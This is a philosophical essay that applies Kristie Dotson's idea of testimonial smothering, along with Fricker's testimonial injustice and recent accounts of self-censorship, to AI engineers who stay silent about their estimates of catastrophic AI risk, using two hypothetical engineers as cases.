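# Testimonial smothering and self-silencing about AI risk

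## Speakers, hearers and claims about AI catastrophe

Testimonial smothering occurs when a speaker cuts her testimony down to what her audience shows it can take in. The philosopher Kristie Dotson coined the term in work on the silencing of oppressed groups, along with "testimonial quieting", an audience's failure to recognise a speaker as someone who knows. The Feminist Wire gives both definitions in an interview with her. Some people who build and study artificial intelligence also keep their views to themselves, including some who think the technology could kill a great many people and others who think such fears are overblown. Whether Dotson's term fits any of these people depends on what a speaker needs from her hearers and on what kind of claim these people are holding back.

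### Testimony and uptake

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something so that she can come to believe or know it on the speaker's word, as when a friend mentions that the bus is late. Much of what anyone knows about history, science, politics and other people comes from testimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, which also describes a long dispute about when a hearer may believe what she hears. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, require her to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. She has such reasons if, for example, her friend has announced new pets before and she went to visit each time and found a puppy. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, think she may believe the speaker unless something counts against the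 speaker or the story. Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him, while non-reductionists have trouble explaining why a reader who accepts an anonymous blogger's word seems gullible.

Both camps, though, allow that a hearer who has no reason to trust a speaker, or has reason to doubt him, can decline to believe him without doing anything wrong. A speaker therefore has no grounds for complaint merely because nobody believes him.

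A hearer has to understand a claim before she can believe or disbelieve it. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what she brings about by saying it. In saying "the ice is thin", she warns a skater; by saying it, she may convince him, frighten him or get him to turn back. Austin held that she has warned him only if he hears the words, grasps their meaning and takes them as a warning. He called this uptake. Uptake doesn't require agreement, so a skater who understands the warning and skates on anyway has still given full uptake.

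Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker has warned or told someone something when uptake fails, that is, when the hearer doesn't recognise what she is doing. William Alston thought she could fairly reply, "I told you all right; perhaps you didn't hear me". Maximilian de Gaynesford finds that reply bizarre and thinks she should say only that she tried. *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake* (2023) cites both remarks and reports two experiments with non-philosophers. Participants read short scenes in which a speaker refuses, warns, tells or promises and the hearer mistakes what she is doing. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that she had done it. Overall, they leaned towards agreeing, most strongly for refusing, followed by warning, telling and promising.

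This dispute is partly about verbs, and it matters little to a speaker with something urgent to get across. Even Alston grants that her purpose in speaking has failed. Hornsby, who builds on Austin, concedes in *Feminism in Philosophy of Language* that ordinary English allows "I warned him, but he didn't realize that I was serious". The concession doesn't undermine her main point that people can say things to one another only where hearers are able and ready to receive them. A speaker can't meet that condition by herself, however skilled or brave she is. The exchange can fail because the message never arrives, because the hearer doesn't know the words, or because he knows every word and still takes a warning for a joke.

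### Credibility and testimonial injustice

A hearer who has understood a speaker must still decide how far to trust her, and usually does so in an instant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that this judgement covers both the speaker's competence and her sincerity. Nobody has time to investigate every speaker, so hearers rely on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a family doctor will know about rashes. Some of these stereotypes are reliable, but others reflect prejudice.

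The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie. Her evidence is decent, because Ripley has the rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father dismisses her with "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He understands exactly what she is alleging, but he gives her less credibility because she is a woman, and so misses the truth about his son.

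Fricker reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for cases that involve prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his opinions on moral philosophy, when in fact he is a medical ethicist. He gets less credibility than he deserves, but the ethicist has made a mistake rather than done him an injustice, and this would be true even if she had searched carelessly. The kind of prejudice that concerns Fricker resists counter-evidence because the hearer has some ethically bad attachment to it.

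It is harder to say what the prejudiced hearer does wrong, apart from any damage that follows. Fricker argues that he wrongs the speaker as a knower, by treating her as a mere source of information and denying her the standing of someone who can inform him. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, doubts that this fits even Marge. The stereotype that raises a woman's standing as a reader of feelings can lower it as a judge of facts, so a hearer who accepts it still treats her as a knower within limits. Crawford argues instead that the hearer wrongs Marge because he cannot justify himself to her, since she could reasonably reject any principle that let people discount her word for being a woman. This account seems easier to apply to technical specialists, whom others routinely trust on one subject and ignore on the next. Others are often right to make that distinction,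 and the test is whether they could defend it to the specialist.

Fricker also sorts testimonial injustices by how far the prejudice reaches. Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, tells a white jury the truth about a rape charge, and the jurors do not believe him. Fricker calls this injustice systematic because the racism that discredits him in court also harms him at work, before the law and in politics. She contrasts it with a panel of journal referees who have a dogmatic prejudice against one research method. Researchers who use the method get less credibility than they should, but the prejudice does not disadvantage them in other areas of life, so Fricker calls the injustice incidental. Incidental injustices can still ruin a life if they keep recurring and strike at the project that makes it worth living. The referees' prejudice concerns what people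 argue and how, a variety that later philosophers discuss as content-focused injustice.

Marge and Tom Robinson both spoke up. Hearers cannot discount what a person never says, so the definition is at best an awkward fit for people who stay silent. Fricker's account of power fits them better. A traffic warden affects how people park even on days when she writes no tickets, because drivers know that she could. Likewise, in a society where women never challenged a man's word, Dickie's father would not have needed to put Marge down, because she would have kept quiet anyway. But Fricker adds that this passive power fades unless someone actively exercises it now and then. So when a person says that she kept quiet because she expected to be dismissed, it is fair to ask whether she or people like her have actually been dismissed.

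### AGI and catastrophic-risk claims

Much of the argument about dangerous AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, this definition is based on output at work and doesn't require consciousness or human-like feeling.

The meaning of "AGI" has shifted, according to the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and many people now use it for what its pioneers would have called superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, one of the pioneers, thinks systems that need the whole internet to learn do not qualify yet. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6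 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI had come. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. Both those who say AGI has arrived and those who disagree could cite Astra's scores, which were 97.6% on a very hard mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on one closer to ordinary office work.

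Confusion about what "AGI" means makes it harder to warn people about the risks. A hearer who thinks that AGI arrived in September, and who has noticed no disaster, may suppose that the claim "AGI could be catastrophic" has already turned out to be false. But the speaker may have meant a far more capable system that nobody has built.

A catastrophic-risk claim is a claim that advanced AI has a serious chance of causing mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control. It need not involve AGI. Someone can believe that AGI is here and harmless, or that a much narrower system could kill millions.

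Claims about AI catastrophe usually state a probability because the catastrophe has not happened. Nothing much like it has happened either, so the speaker cannot count past cases as an insurer counts house fires. She relies on arguments and on observations of how present systems behave, and the probability she gives is how confident these leave her. A speaker who says 10% thinks that the catastrophe will probably not happen but is likely enough to act on, just as an engineer who gave a bridge a 10% chance of falling down would close it. A hearer can easily catch only half of this and take the claim as either a prophecy of doom or an admission that there is nothing to worry about.

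### Two engineers

Suppose that Ruth, an engineer at a large AI company, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years at 10% but has told nobody. Colin, who sits at the next desk, does similar work and has read the same arguments. He puts the chance at 0.1% and thinks that people who exaggerate the danger are pushing everyone towards bad decisions, but he hasn't told anybody either.

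Nobody can check either engineer's figure by direct observation, and waiting will do little to settle which of them to trust. Suppose a hearer starts out thinking each figure equally likely to be right, and then twenty years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that outcome was 0.9 on Ruth's figure and 0.999 on Colin's. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the hearer's confidence in Ruth's figure should fall from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. A catastrophe would favour Ruth's figure by a hundred to one, but by then her testimony would be no use to anyone.

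Credentials only partly help a hearer judge claims about AI catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who identify a plant as poison oak, one who knows a little about plants and one with a doctorate in plant biology who studies that species. Ruth and Colin fall somewhere between the two. They know a great deal about how to build AI systems, which is relevant, but neither they nor anyone else has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. A hearer who cannot follow their arguments has to rely largely on her impression of the speaker, so both prejudice and honest doubt can easily influence her judgement.

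Ruth and Colin could each speak to colleagues, managers or the public. Colleagues would follow the reasoning but might mistake the intent. Ruth's estimate can sound like an accusation against everyone in the room, and Colin's can sound like an announcement that he does not care about safety. Managers may understand both engineers perfectly well, but they also decide on pay and promotion, so being understood would not protect either engineer. Members of the public have much less power over the engineers' careers, but many could not follow the technical argument. They might think Ruth is advertising a very powerful product and Colin is a company spokesman. On Austin's view, Ruth has not warned an audience that takes her warning for advertising.

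Someone who keeps quiet about AI risk may have been wronged, may have chosen silence, or neither, and these cases can look identical from the outside. Perhaps Ruth raised her worry once over lunch, her colleagues were laughing about killer robots before she had finished, and she has talked only about software faults ever since. That might be a wrong, though one would need to know more about the laughter before blaming prejudice for it. Or perhaps her colleagues would hear her out, but she holds back because she expects to have more influence later if she seems moderate now. In that case the silence is her own choice, whether or not it is a good one. Or perhaps her colleagues share her worry, but nobody mentions it because each assumes the rest would laugh. Ruth has then misjudged her options, and her colleagues have not wronged her.

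Colin's silence takes the same forms. On a team where most people fear catastrophe, he may be the one they laugh at. Fricker holds that the credibility a speaker deserves depends on the evidence that she is offering the truth, not on whether she turns out to be right. One can therefore ask whether hearers have wronged Ruth or Colin without settling how dangerous AI is. Hearers could have wronged both engineers, even though the two estimates cannot both be correct.

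## Testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering

Testimonial injustice happens to people who have spoken, so the term doesn't cover Ruth and Colin, who have not. Dotson's work covers both people who speak without being heard and people who give up before speaking. Her interest in silence began early. She told The Feminist Wire that when she was fifteen, her family became homeless and had to split up, with her mother and baby sister living in the car. She tried to explain what they needed, but even people willing to help "didn't know how to listen", and eventually she stopped talking. She remembers her silence as sometimes forced, sometimes coerced and sometimes the best option. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), she tries to distinguish such silences by how the hearers failed the speaker.

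### Predictable ignorance

Dotson calls ignorance "reliable" when one could predict it from a gap in what a person has had the means to learn. When reliable ignorance harms someone in a particular context, she calls it pernicious ignorance. Vince (2018), in *Testimonial Smothering and Pornography*, gives the example of a man who doesn't understand how painful periods can be. His ignorance is pernicious if he is a woman's boss and refuses her sick leave because of it.

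Dotson calls the gap situated ignorance when it comes from a person's place in society, as it often does. Vince contrasts this with ordinary gaps in knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about football could learn a lot about it fairly easily, but an upper-class woman would find it much harder to learn what working-class motherhood is like. Vince thinks people are probably not to blame for situated ignorance, though they may have a duty to find out where they are likely to have it.

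Dotson combines this idea with Hornsby's point that speakers depend on hearers who are able and ready to receive what they say. She defines epistemic violence as a hearer's failure to meet this dependence because of pernicious ignorance. The hearer need not intend any harm, but the ignorance must be predictable, so someone who mishears a warning because a train is passing does not commit epistemic violence. Fricker would call a hearer's mistake an injustice only if it came from prejudice, whereas on Dotson's account a hearer without prejudice can still silence people because of something he was never likely to learn.

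Vince holds that when someone silences herself because of a hearer's reliable ignorance, the silence is already a harm, and she reports that Dotson agrees. If so, any predictable ignorance that silences someone is automatically pernicious, and the requirement of harm rules out very little. Whether a silence counts as the result of epistemic violence then depends mostly on whether the hearer's ignorance was predictable.

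### Quieting

In Dotson's main example of quieting, hearers do not take Black women seriously because the hearers are ignorant about Black women as knowers. The women have spoken, but their hearers do not think they have learned anything.

Testimonial quieting is different from ordinary disbelief. On the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Dotson retells a story from the law professor Patricia Williams, who is Black. Williams knocked at the door of a shop in Soho, and the person working there looked her up and down and told her the shop was closed, though she could see people shopping inside. When she later described this as an experience of racism, listeners kept suggesting other explanations. Dotson says that doubting whether this was racism is "totally different" from doubting whether Williams can testify to racism. A listener who doubts that it was racism can ask Williams for her reasons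 and weigh them, but one who doubts that she can testify to racism will not accept that her reasons count as reasons, although he would seldom treat an expert who appears on the news that way. By the same standard, a colleague who tells Ruth that 10% is far too high has not quieted her, as long as he thinks she is the sort of person who could know.

Williams also faces what Dotson, following the philosopher Marilyn Frye, calls a double bind, in which every option is bad. Each time she tells the story, she risks losing more credibility. If she stops telling it, her listeners will go on thinking that such things rarely happen.

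### Smothering

A speaker who smothers her testimony withholds some or all of it herself, but Dotson regards the silence as coerced because something about the hearers has pushed her into it. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, points out that people also hold back testimony for innocent reasons, such as wanting to avoid giving offence or to end a conversation that has gone on too long.

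Dotson describes three circumstances that mark out smothering:

1. The content of the testimony is unsafe and risky.
2. The audience shows the speaker that it is testimonially incompetent with respect to that content.
3. This incompetence follows, or appears to follow, from pernicious ignorance.

Testimony is "unsafe" if the audience could easily fail to understand it fully, and "risky" if it could lead to false beliefs that cause social, political or material harm. Dotson's example, which draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the silence of some women of colour about domestic violence. A Black woman whose husband beats her may tell no one outside her community, because outsiders might take her report as proof that Black men are violent. That would harm Black people in general, but her silence harms her and other victims. In a passage quoted in Mohamed's *A Taxonomy of Testimonial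 Smothering* (2022), Dotson writes only that smothering "or some other form of coerced silencing" may be going on when a speaker gives in to this pressure to stay silent.

Warman describes smothering as the result of anticipated quieting, but this example doesn't quite fit. The outsiders might well accept that the woman knows what her husband did and believe everything she says about him. Their mistake would be to then draw the wrong conclusions about other men. So a speaker may have reason to smother her testimony even when she expects her hearers to believe her.

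Dotson illustrates the second circumstance with Cassandra Byers Harvin's essay "Conversations I Can't Have". Harvin was working in a public library when a white woman asked what she was researching. Harvin answered, "raising black sons in this society". The woman promptly asked, "How is that any different from raising white sons?", in a tone that suggested Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin politely pretended to be running out of time and left. Someone who wanted to learn might have asked the same question, but Harvin could tell from the way the woman asked it that the woman thought she already had the answer.

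The library conversation also illustrates the third circumstance. The woman had probably never had to raise a Black child in the United States, so she could be expected not to know how it differs and not to realise that she didn't know. Mohamed counts two harms, the woman's doubt that Harvin had anything worth knowing to offer and Harvin's silence. It is less obvious what Harvin would have risked by answering. The woman was a stranger with no apparent power over her, and perhaps the worst likely outcome was that the woman would leave more convinced that Black mothers exaggerate.

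Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, classify smothering as a kind of paternalism, since the speaker interferes with her audience's inquiry for their benefit and without consulting them. This seems to fit a doctor who withholds confusing statistics from a patient better than it fits Harvin, who apparently left for her own sake. They are right, though, that the audience also loses something, since the woman in the library never found out what was wrong with her question.

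### Competent hearers who are lost

Testimonial competence is a hearer's ability to follow testimony, or at least to notice where she fails to follow it. Mohamed imagines a philosophy student who sits in on a neuroscience class with no background in the subject. She fails to understand much of the class, but she can tell which parts, so she is a competent hearer. According to Vince, Dotson's own example is herself as a layperson at a lecture on nuclear physics.

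The student counts as competent because her awareness of her limits protects the lecturer, though this may sound like a generous use of the word. She can ask a question, look something up or put off forming an opinion, and she is unlikely to confidently spread a false version of the lecture. The woman in the library, by contrast, saw no gap in her understanding, so she had no reason to ask Harvin to fill it. A hearer is incompetent only if she fails to understand and also fails to notice that she hasn't understood.

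A competent hearer can therefore know very little, and can disagree with the speaker. Someone who fully understands an argument and thinks it is wrong is competent, even if he says so rudely. A speaker may avoid him because he is unpleasant to talk to, but she is not then limiting her testimony to what he can understand.

The definition also explains why teachers do not smother their testimony when they simplify it. Mohamed describes a teacher who leaves the harder parts of molecular biology out of her first lesson. Her students know they are beginners, and she can add the rest when they are ready.

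### Whether all three circumstances are necessary

Dotson writes that each of the three circumstances "must" hold, which makes them sound like necessary conditions. But Warman reads her as describing what systematically accompanies smothering, without giving necessary or sufficient conditions. Vince finds the text unclear and leaves the question open because her own cases meet all three. Mohamed argues in a footnote that at least the first two are needed, though elsewhere in the thesis she writes as if all three were. She reasons that a hearer who has given no sign of incompetence has done the speaker no epistemic violence, and that the speaker has merely chosen to avoid a subject that might cause conflict. She is less strict about the third, and allows that the incompetence might come from something other than ignorance, such as prejudice.

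There is a good case for keeping the first two conditions. Without the first, the term would cover a physicist at a party who tells a know-all that she "works with computers" to avoid the conversation. He is an incompetent hearer, but little is at stake. Without the second, it would cover a speaker who has badly misjudged a hearer who would have understood her. The third matters most to anyone who wants to call smothering a form of oppression, because it distinguishes hearers who have a lasting gap in their knowledge from those who are merely tired or drunk.

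Vince and Warman want to loosen the second circumstance. They adopt an amendment from an unpublished paper by Beecroft, which requires only that the audience fail to show that it is competent. Beecroft argues that speakers often have good grounds to expect incompetence before anyone has responded. Where false beliefs about rape are widespread, for example, a woman has reason to keep quiet about an assault until a listener shows that he does not share them. Dotson's domestic violence example seems to need something like this amendment, since it involves the general public and no particular hearer who has said anything to show incompetence.

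However, almost any silence on a risky subject could meet the amended condition, because hardly any audience demonstrates in advance that it can understand a given piece of testimony. The condition is plausible only where the speaker has other evidence about people like her listeners, such as how they have treated others who spoke.

Speakers can also be wrong about their audience. Mohamed considers the objection that some speakers smother their testimony unnecessarily. She replies that one should generally trust a credible speaker's judgement, because reliable ignorance is predictable and therefore easy to detect, and that a speaker is unlikely to be mistaken about all three circumstances. But a speaker who is wrong about the second alone has still silenced herself unnecessarily. The reply is also more convincing for Harvin, who had presumably had many such conversations, than for someone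 who has never raised the subject and is guessing. Vince assumes that the speakers in her cases have reasonable grounds for their beliefs about their hearers, which anyone applying the concept to real people would have to check.

### Domestic violence in the clinic

Warman uses Dotson's idea of smothering to explain why many women who have suffered domestic violence do not tell doctors or nurses about it. He cites studies from the 1990s in which about two-thirds did not, and later work suggesting that practitioners identify only 5% of patients with such a history. In his version, smothering occurs when misunderstanding would probably have serious consequences, the audience has shown that it cannot handle the testimony, and its lack of competence follows from "pernicious, non-culpable ignorance".

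Warman uses "non-culpable" to show that by "ignorance" he means a simple lack of knowledge, not an insult. The word should not be read as an extra condition. If a doctor skipped the training on domestic violence because he preferred not to know, his ignorance would be culpable, but his patients would be just as silent.

There is good evidence of ignorance about domestic violence among medical staff. In a survey of 275 nurses, 92% said that middle- and upper-class women were unlikely to experience it. A review of research on why practitioners fail to ask patients about abuse found that over two-thirds of the literature mentioned a lack of knowledge, education or training.

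The patients' fears are more mixed. Some women expected staff to blame them for the abuse. Some immigrant women feared deportation, and some mothers did not want doctors to examine their children for sexual abuse. In a 1990s study by McCauley and colleagues, a third of the women said they had kept quiet for fear of what their abuser would do. This last fear does not fit the concept of testimonial smothering well, because a doctor could understand a patient perfectly and her abuser could still find out and beat her. Dotson's account concerns the false beliefs that hearers might form. Warman admits that he is extending it to cover hearers' contempt and what they might do with the information.

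His most telling evidence is that half of the women whom McCauley and colleagues surveyed said posters or brochures were enough to reassure them that they could speak. A poster can suggest that the people in the clinic will know what a patient is talking about, but it cannot restrain a violent husband or change immigration law. If posters were enough for half of the women, doubts about the hearers were probably a large part of what had kept them quiet. This inference is uncertain, since a brochure that promised confidentiality would have eased other fears as well. Still, the finding supports Beecroft's amendment by suggesting that patients assume hearers are incompetent until they see some sign to the contrary.

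Warman presents this account as an inference to the best explanation and accepts that it doesn't cover every patient. Some women do not recognise what has happened to them as abuse, and others stay silent for reasons that involve no epistemic injustice.

### Emptying, altering and echoing

Harvin said nothing at all about raising Black sons once the woman had asked her question. Mohamed notices that all of Dotson's examples are like this, and argues that a speaker can also smother her testimony while staying on the subject. She distinguishes three forms:

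| Form | What the speaker does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying | Removes everything relevant to the subject | A colleague asks Ruth what worries her about the next model, and she talks about the launch date |
| Altering | Substitutes something relevant that is compatible with what she would have said | Ruth gives a talk on AI risk and replaces "extinction" with "misuse" |
| Echoing | Substitutes something relevant that contradicts what she would have said | Colin's teammates all put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and he says that he does too |

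The AI examples show only what each form would look like. Whether Ruth or Colin smothered testimony depends on whether the three circumstances were present. Ruth, for example, might have chosen the word "misuse" because her talk was about criminals.

Mohamed takes her main case of altering from an essay by Leila Ahmed. At a women's studies conference in 1980, Ahmed heard three Arab women speak about women in Islam and repeatedly objected from the audience because she thought they were playing down women's oppression. Two years later she wrote that she understood why. American audiences already "knew" that Muslims were backward and that Muslim women were utterly degraded, and one American feminist had insisted to her that Islam regarded women as having no souls. A frank account would have confirmed these beliefs, so the panellists gave a milder one, which Mohamed regards as compatible with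 what they would otherwise have said. This explanation is Ahmed's, however, and the panellists may simply have held a milder view than she did. Altered testimony is hard for others to identify because it sounds like a moderate opinion.

Mohamed illustrates echoing with a case from Vince, in which Edina agrees to sex she does not want because she fears her partner will be violent or leave her if she refuses. In Mohamed's own example, Ali, the only non-white employee at a company, thinks its monthly diversity workshop is just for show. When the chief executive tells a staff meeting that the company is becoming more inclusive and asks everyone's opinion, Ali fears losing his job and agrees.

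One objection is that a speaker who says the opposite of what she thinks has not cut her testimony down. Mohamed answers that she must suppress what she would have said before she can replace it, which seems right. In Ali's case, Mohamed infers the chief executive's incompetence from his belief that a monthly workshop has made the company inclusive, but this shows only that he and Ali disagree. The chief executive might understand Ali's criticism very well and fire him for it. Ali would then have echoed him out of fear of punishment, and it is doubtful whether that is testimonial smothering in Dotson's sense. Vince is more careful about Edina's case, arguing that Edina's partner may believe myths about rape that stop him from recognising a refusal as sincere.

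The three forms leave a speaker with different amounts of freedom. Mohamed thinks the speaker can still object while emptying or altering her testimony. In one of her examples, a woman called Salwa attends a workshop on the challenges women face at work, where several men take over the discussion and dismiss complaints about them as "feminist nonsense". Salwa had told the organisers that she would take part, so they can guess why she says nothing and leaves early. People who recognise a silence as an objection can punish it like one, but Mohamed argues that the speaker can at least deny objecting if anyone confronts her, and claim that she had nothing to add.

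A speaker who echoes others has no such cover, because she has said something she does not believe and other people will reasonably hold her to it. If Colin tells his team that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, his manager may plan around that figure, and a colleague who privately shares his doubts will assume he is worried.

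## Other reasons for keeping quiet

Ali praised his company's diversity workshop because he was afraid of losing his job. This may not have been smothering in Dotson's sense, but something still went wrong. People also keep quiet out of kindness, because they no longer trust their own opinion, or because they think someone else knows better, and there is often nothing wrong with that.

### Refrainment from speech

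Newspapers and campaigners tend to call any such silence "self-censorship". Dea objects in *On Silence* that this word implies blame before anyone knows why the person kept quiet. She proposes "refrainment from speech" as the neutral term and would reserve "self-censorship" for bad cases.

Her main example is a 2017 survey of American students by the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, a free-speech group. The group announced that a majority of students censored themselves in class. It based this on the 54% who said they had at some point stopped themselves from sharing an idea there, though none of the questions mentioned self-censorship. Asked why they had held back, 53% of these students said they thought they might be wrong, the most common answer, and 48% said another student might judge them. Reports about AI workers need the same care. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety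 in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damage to their reputations, but that can mean fear of looking disloyal or merely fear of looking silly.

Another reason philosophers find the term "self-censorship" awkward is that censorship normally involves one person stopping another from saying something, whereas here the speaker stops herself. John Horton, whose work Dea draws on, points out that if the decision is really the speaker's own, it is hard to see why it counts as censorship, and if she is only carrying out someone else's wishes, it is ordinary censorship. He places cases on a continuum between the two. Philip Cook and Conrad Heilmann instead divide them into public self-censorship, where the speaker has absorbed the views of an actual censor, and private self-censorship, where there is no outside censor or none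 that matters.

Dea sorts refrainment by the speaker's reasons and by the consequences. Someone who stays quiet so that others can have a turn has a good reason and does some good. Dea's example of a bad reason and a harmful result is a childhood classmate who let the hamster escape and wouldn't own up, so the teacher punished everyone. Dea gives no general verdict on people who have good reasons but do harm, and thinks we may have to judge these cases individually.

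Consequences are an especially poor basis for judging silence about AI catastrophe. If Ruth keeps her estimate to herself, the harm depends largely on how dangerous AI is, which she and Colin disagree about.

### Voluntary and non-voluntary silence

Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, focuses on the speaker's reasons. He uses "self-censorship" for any voluntary restraint on one's own speech, good or bad. This usage is more convenient than Dea's because one can apply the word before deciding whether anyone did wrong. In his view, a woman who hides her faith because she would be burned at the stake for it has not censored herself, since she had no reasonable alternative.

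According to Elford, silence is non-voluntary to the extent that a person keeps quiet to avoid unreasonable consequences, whether for herself or for others, such as her family in a dictatorship. The danger doesn't have to be real, as long as it is reasonable for her to believe in it. Someone who obeys a gunman has no real choice even if the gun turns out to be a replica. Likewise, if a person reasonably judges that stating a view would destroy her career, her silence is non-voluntary even if protections she couldn't have known about would have saved her. But if she fears only a mild rebuke from friends, her silence is voluntary and she is partly responsible for it.

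Elford leaves open how severe a feared penalty must be, between a mild rebuke and a ruined career, to make silence non-voluntary, and whether groundless fears can do so. Many AI employees who keep quiet are probably among these unclear cases. One of his examples suggests that the penalty must be quite severe. Clarke, a primary school teacher, disagrees strongly with what his school teaches about sexual morality but says nothing because he fears for his job. Elford treats this as self-censorship, so he apparently thinks that silence can be voluntary even when speaking would risk a person's job. An engineer who could easily find another post would then be silent voluntarily, like Clarke, but one who expected every AI company to turn her away would not.

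Legal limits on speech also raise the question of whether silence is voluntary. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding restrictions. Whether such employees are silent voluntarily depends on what would happen to them if they spoke. Even coerced silence can be harmless, as in Dea's example of non-disclosure agreements in research and development.

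Dotson uses "coerced" more loosely than this. She counts Harvin's silence in the library as coerced, but it was voluntary by Elford's test, since Harvin seems to have had little to lose by speaking. A speaker can therefore smother her testimony even when she had a reasonable option of speaking, and the severity of the threat doesn't determine whether Dotson's term applies.

### Acquiescence

Elford's main claim is that self-censorship is pernicious to the extent that the speaker acquiesces in other people's judgement of what she may say or believe. He imagines Nate, who opposes gun control, at two dinner parties. At the first, a guest who recently lost her child in a mass shooting argues tearfully for stricter laws. Nate says nothing because he thinks it would be wrong to argue with her. At the second, the guests call opponents of gun control "callous" and "irrational", and Nate says nothing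 because he expects them to throw him out if he disagrees. He acquiesces only at the second party, where he lets a standard he rejects decide what he says.

Elford argues that this is bad because Nate gives up some of his moral autonomy. He still thinks for himself, but he acts as if the other guests had an authority he doesn't believe they have. Elford considers it worse when the hidden belief is central to who someone is, so concealing one's religion is sadder than concealing one's choice of the greatest basketball player.

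Fear of other people's reactions does not always lead to acquiescence. Mariane, another of Elford's characters, goes to a job interview and hides a serious mistake from her past work because it casts doubt on her competence. In a second version, she hides that she used to work for a socialist policy unit, because she has reason to think the interviewer despises socialists. She wants the job equally in both versions, but only the second involves hiding from a judgement she does not share about which beliefs are acceptable.

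A speaker can also accept a limit on her speech without agreeing with the opinion behind it. Jeannette is a creationist who teaches evolution because she thinks the school is entitled to set the syllabus. Julius, who has just finished his doctorate, drops a view from a conference talk because his mentor calls it incoherent and he thinks she is probably right, though her arguments haven't convinced him. Elford regards both silences as benign. If Julius instead keeps quiet because he fears a poor reference from his mentor, he acquiesces to some extent, but less than if he thought her opinion of his work was mere prejudice.

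Good motives do not always make a silence benign. Suppose the second dinner is a birthday party for Nate's friend Micah, and Nate keeps quiet mainly to avoid spoiling the evening. He has a moral reason, but only because the other guests would react in a way he thinks is unreasonable. Elford compares this to a robber who threatens your best friend instead of you. It is still robbery even though you hand over your money for your friend's sake.

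In Dotson's example, a Black woman hides her husband's violence from outsiders. She may sincerely believe that she ought to protect other Black people from a stereotype, but they need that protection only because outsiders hold the stereotype. A speaker's moral reason for staying silent therefore doesn't rule out smothering.

### Festenstein and Messina

Elford developed his account partly in response to two earlier ones. In *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, Festenstein (2018) holds that someone censors herself, in the political sense, when she withholds something one would have expected her to say, has meaningful control over that decision, and makes it because of a problematic relationship of power or influence. He distinguishes this from tact and from tactical caution, such as a negotiator's. He also distinguishes it from the restraint John Rawls asked of citizens, which was to defend coercive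 laws with reasons that people of other religions and philosophies could accept.

Elford has three objections. The first is that Festenstein doesn't say which power relationships are problematic, though Elford concedes that Festenstein may have wanted only a framework in which people could argue about that. The second is that Festenstein lumps together very different ways of silencing people. For example, Deborah and Hercule are both atheists who keep hearing that atheism is "evil heresy". Deborah remains an atheist but hides it to avoid her peers' disapproval. Hercule hears the message so often that he comes to believe it, though nobody has given him a good argument for it. Elford thinks Festenstein has to count both as the bad kind of self-censorship, even though only Deborah is holding anything back.

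The third objection concerns Nathan, a student who keeps his politics to himself because he has good reason to believe stories that professors mark students down for certain opinions. The stories are false, so no professor is misusing power over him, and Festenstein seems unable to explain why Nathan's silence is still regrettable. Elford answers that it is regrettable because of Nathan's reason for it, which was to avoid a penalty for views he thinks he is entitled to hold.

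J. P. Messina, like Elford, looks at the speaker's reasons. He says that people censor themselves when they keep quiet for fear of personal consequences, but merely restrain themselves when they sincerely judge a remark unsuitable. Messina meant this mainly as a definition, but Elford thinks it is nearly right as a test of which silences are bad. However, Mariane fears personal consequences when she hides her mistake at work, and her silence isn't especially troubling. Nate's silence at Micah's birthday party is troubling even though he is worried about his friend rather than himself.

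Elford's own account works well for Deborah. She risks only discomfort, so her silence is voluntary, and she rejects the judgement she is giving in to. Hercule's case is harder for the account to explain. He now shares the judgement, so he isn't acquiescing in anything, yet what has happened to him seems worse than what has happened to Deborah. Elford can reply that he never claimed acquiescence was the only thing that could be wrong with a silence. That seems fair, but it means a speaker's silence can still be wrong in some way even if she agrees with the people who want her to be quiet.

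It is also unclear whether Festenstein would count Hercule as self-censoring. He says that when critics accuse newspapers of self-censorship for not printing cartoons of Muhammad, they mean that the editors gave in, not that the editors have come to think the cartoons blasphemous. But he lists "ideological domination" among the forms of power that could explain self-censorship, and Hercule seems to have suffered from something like it.

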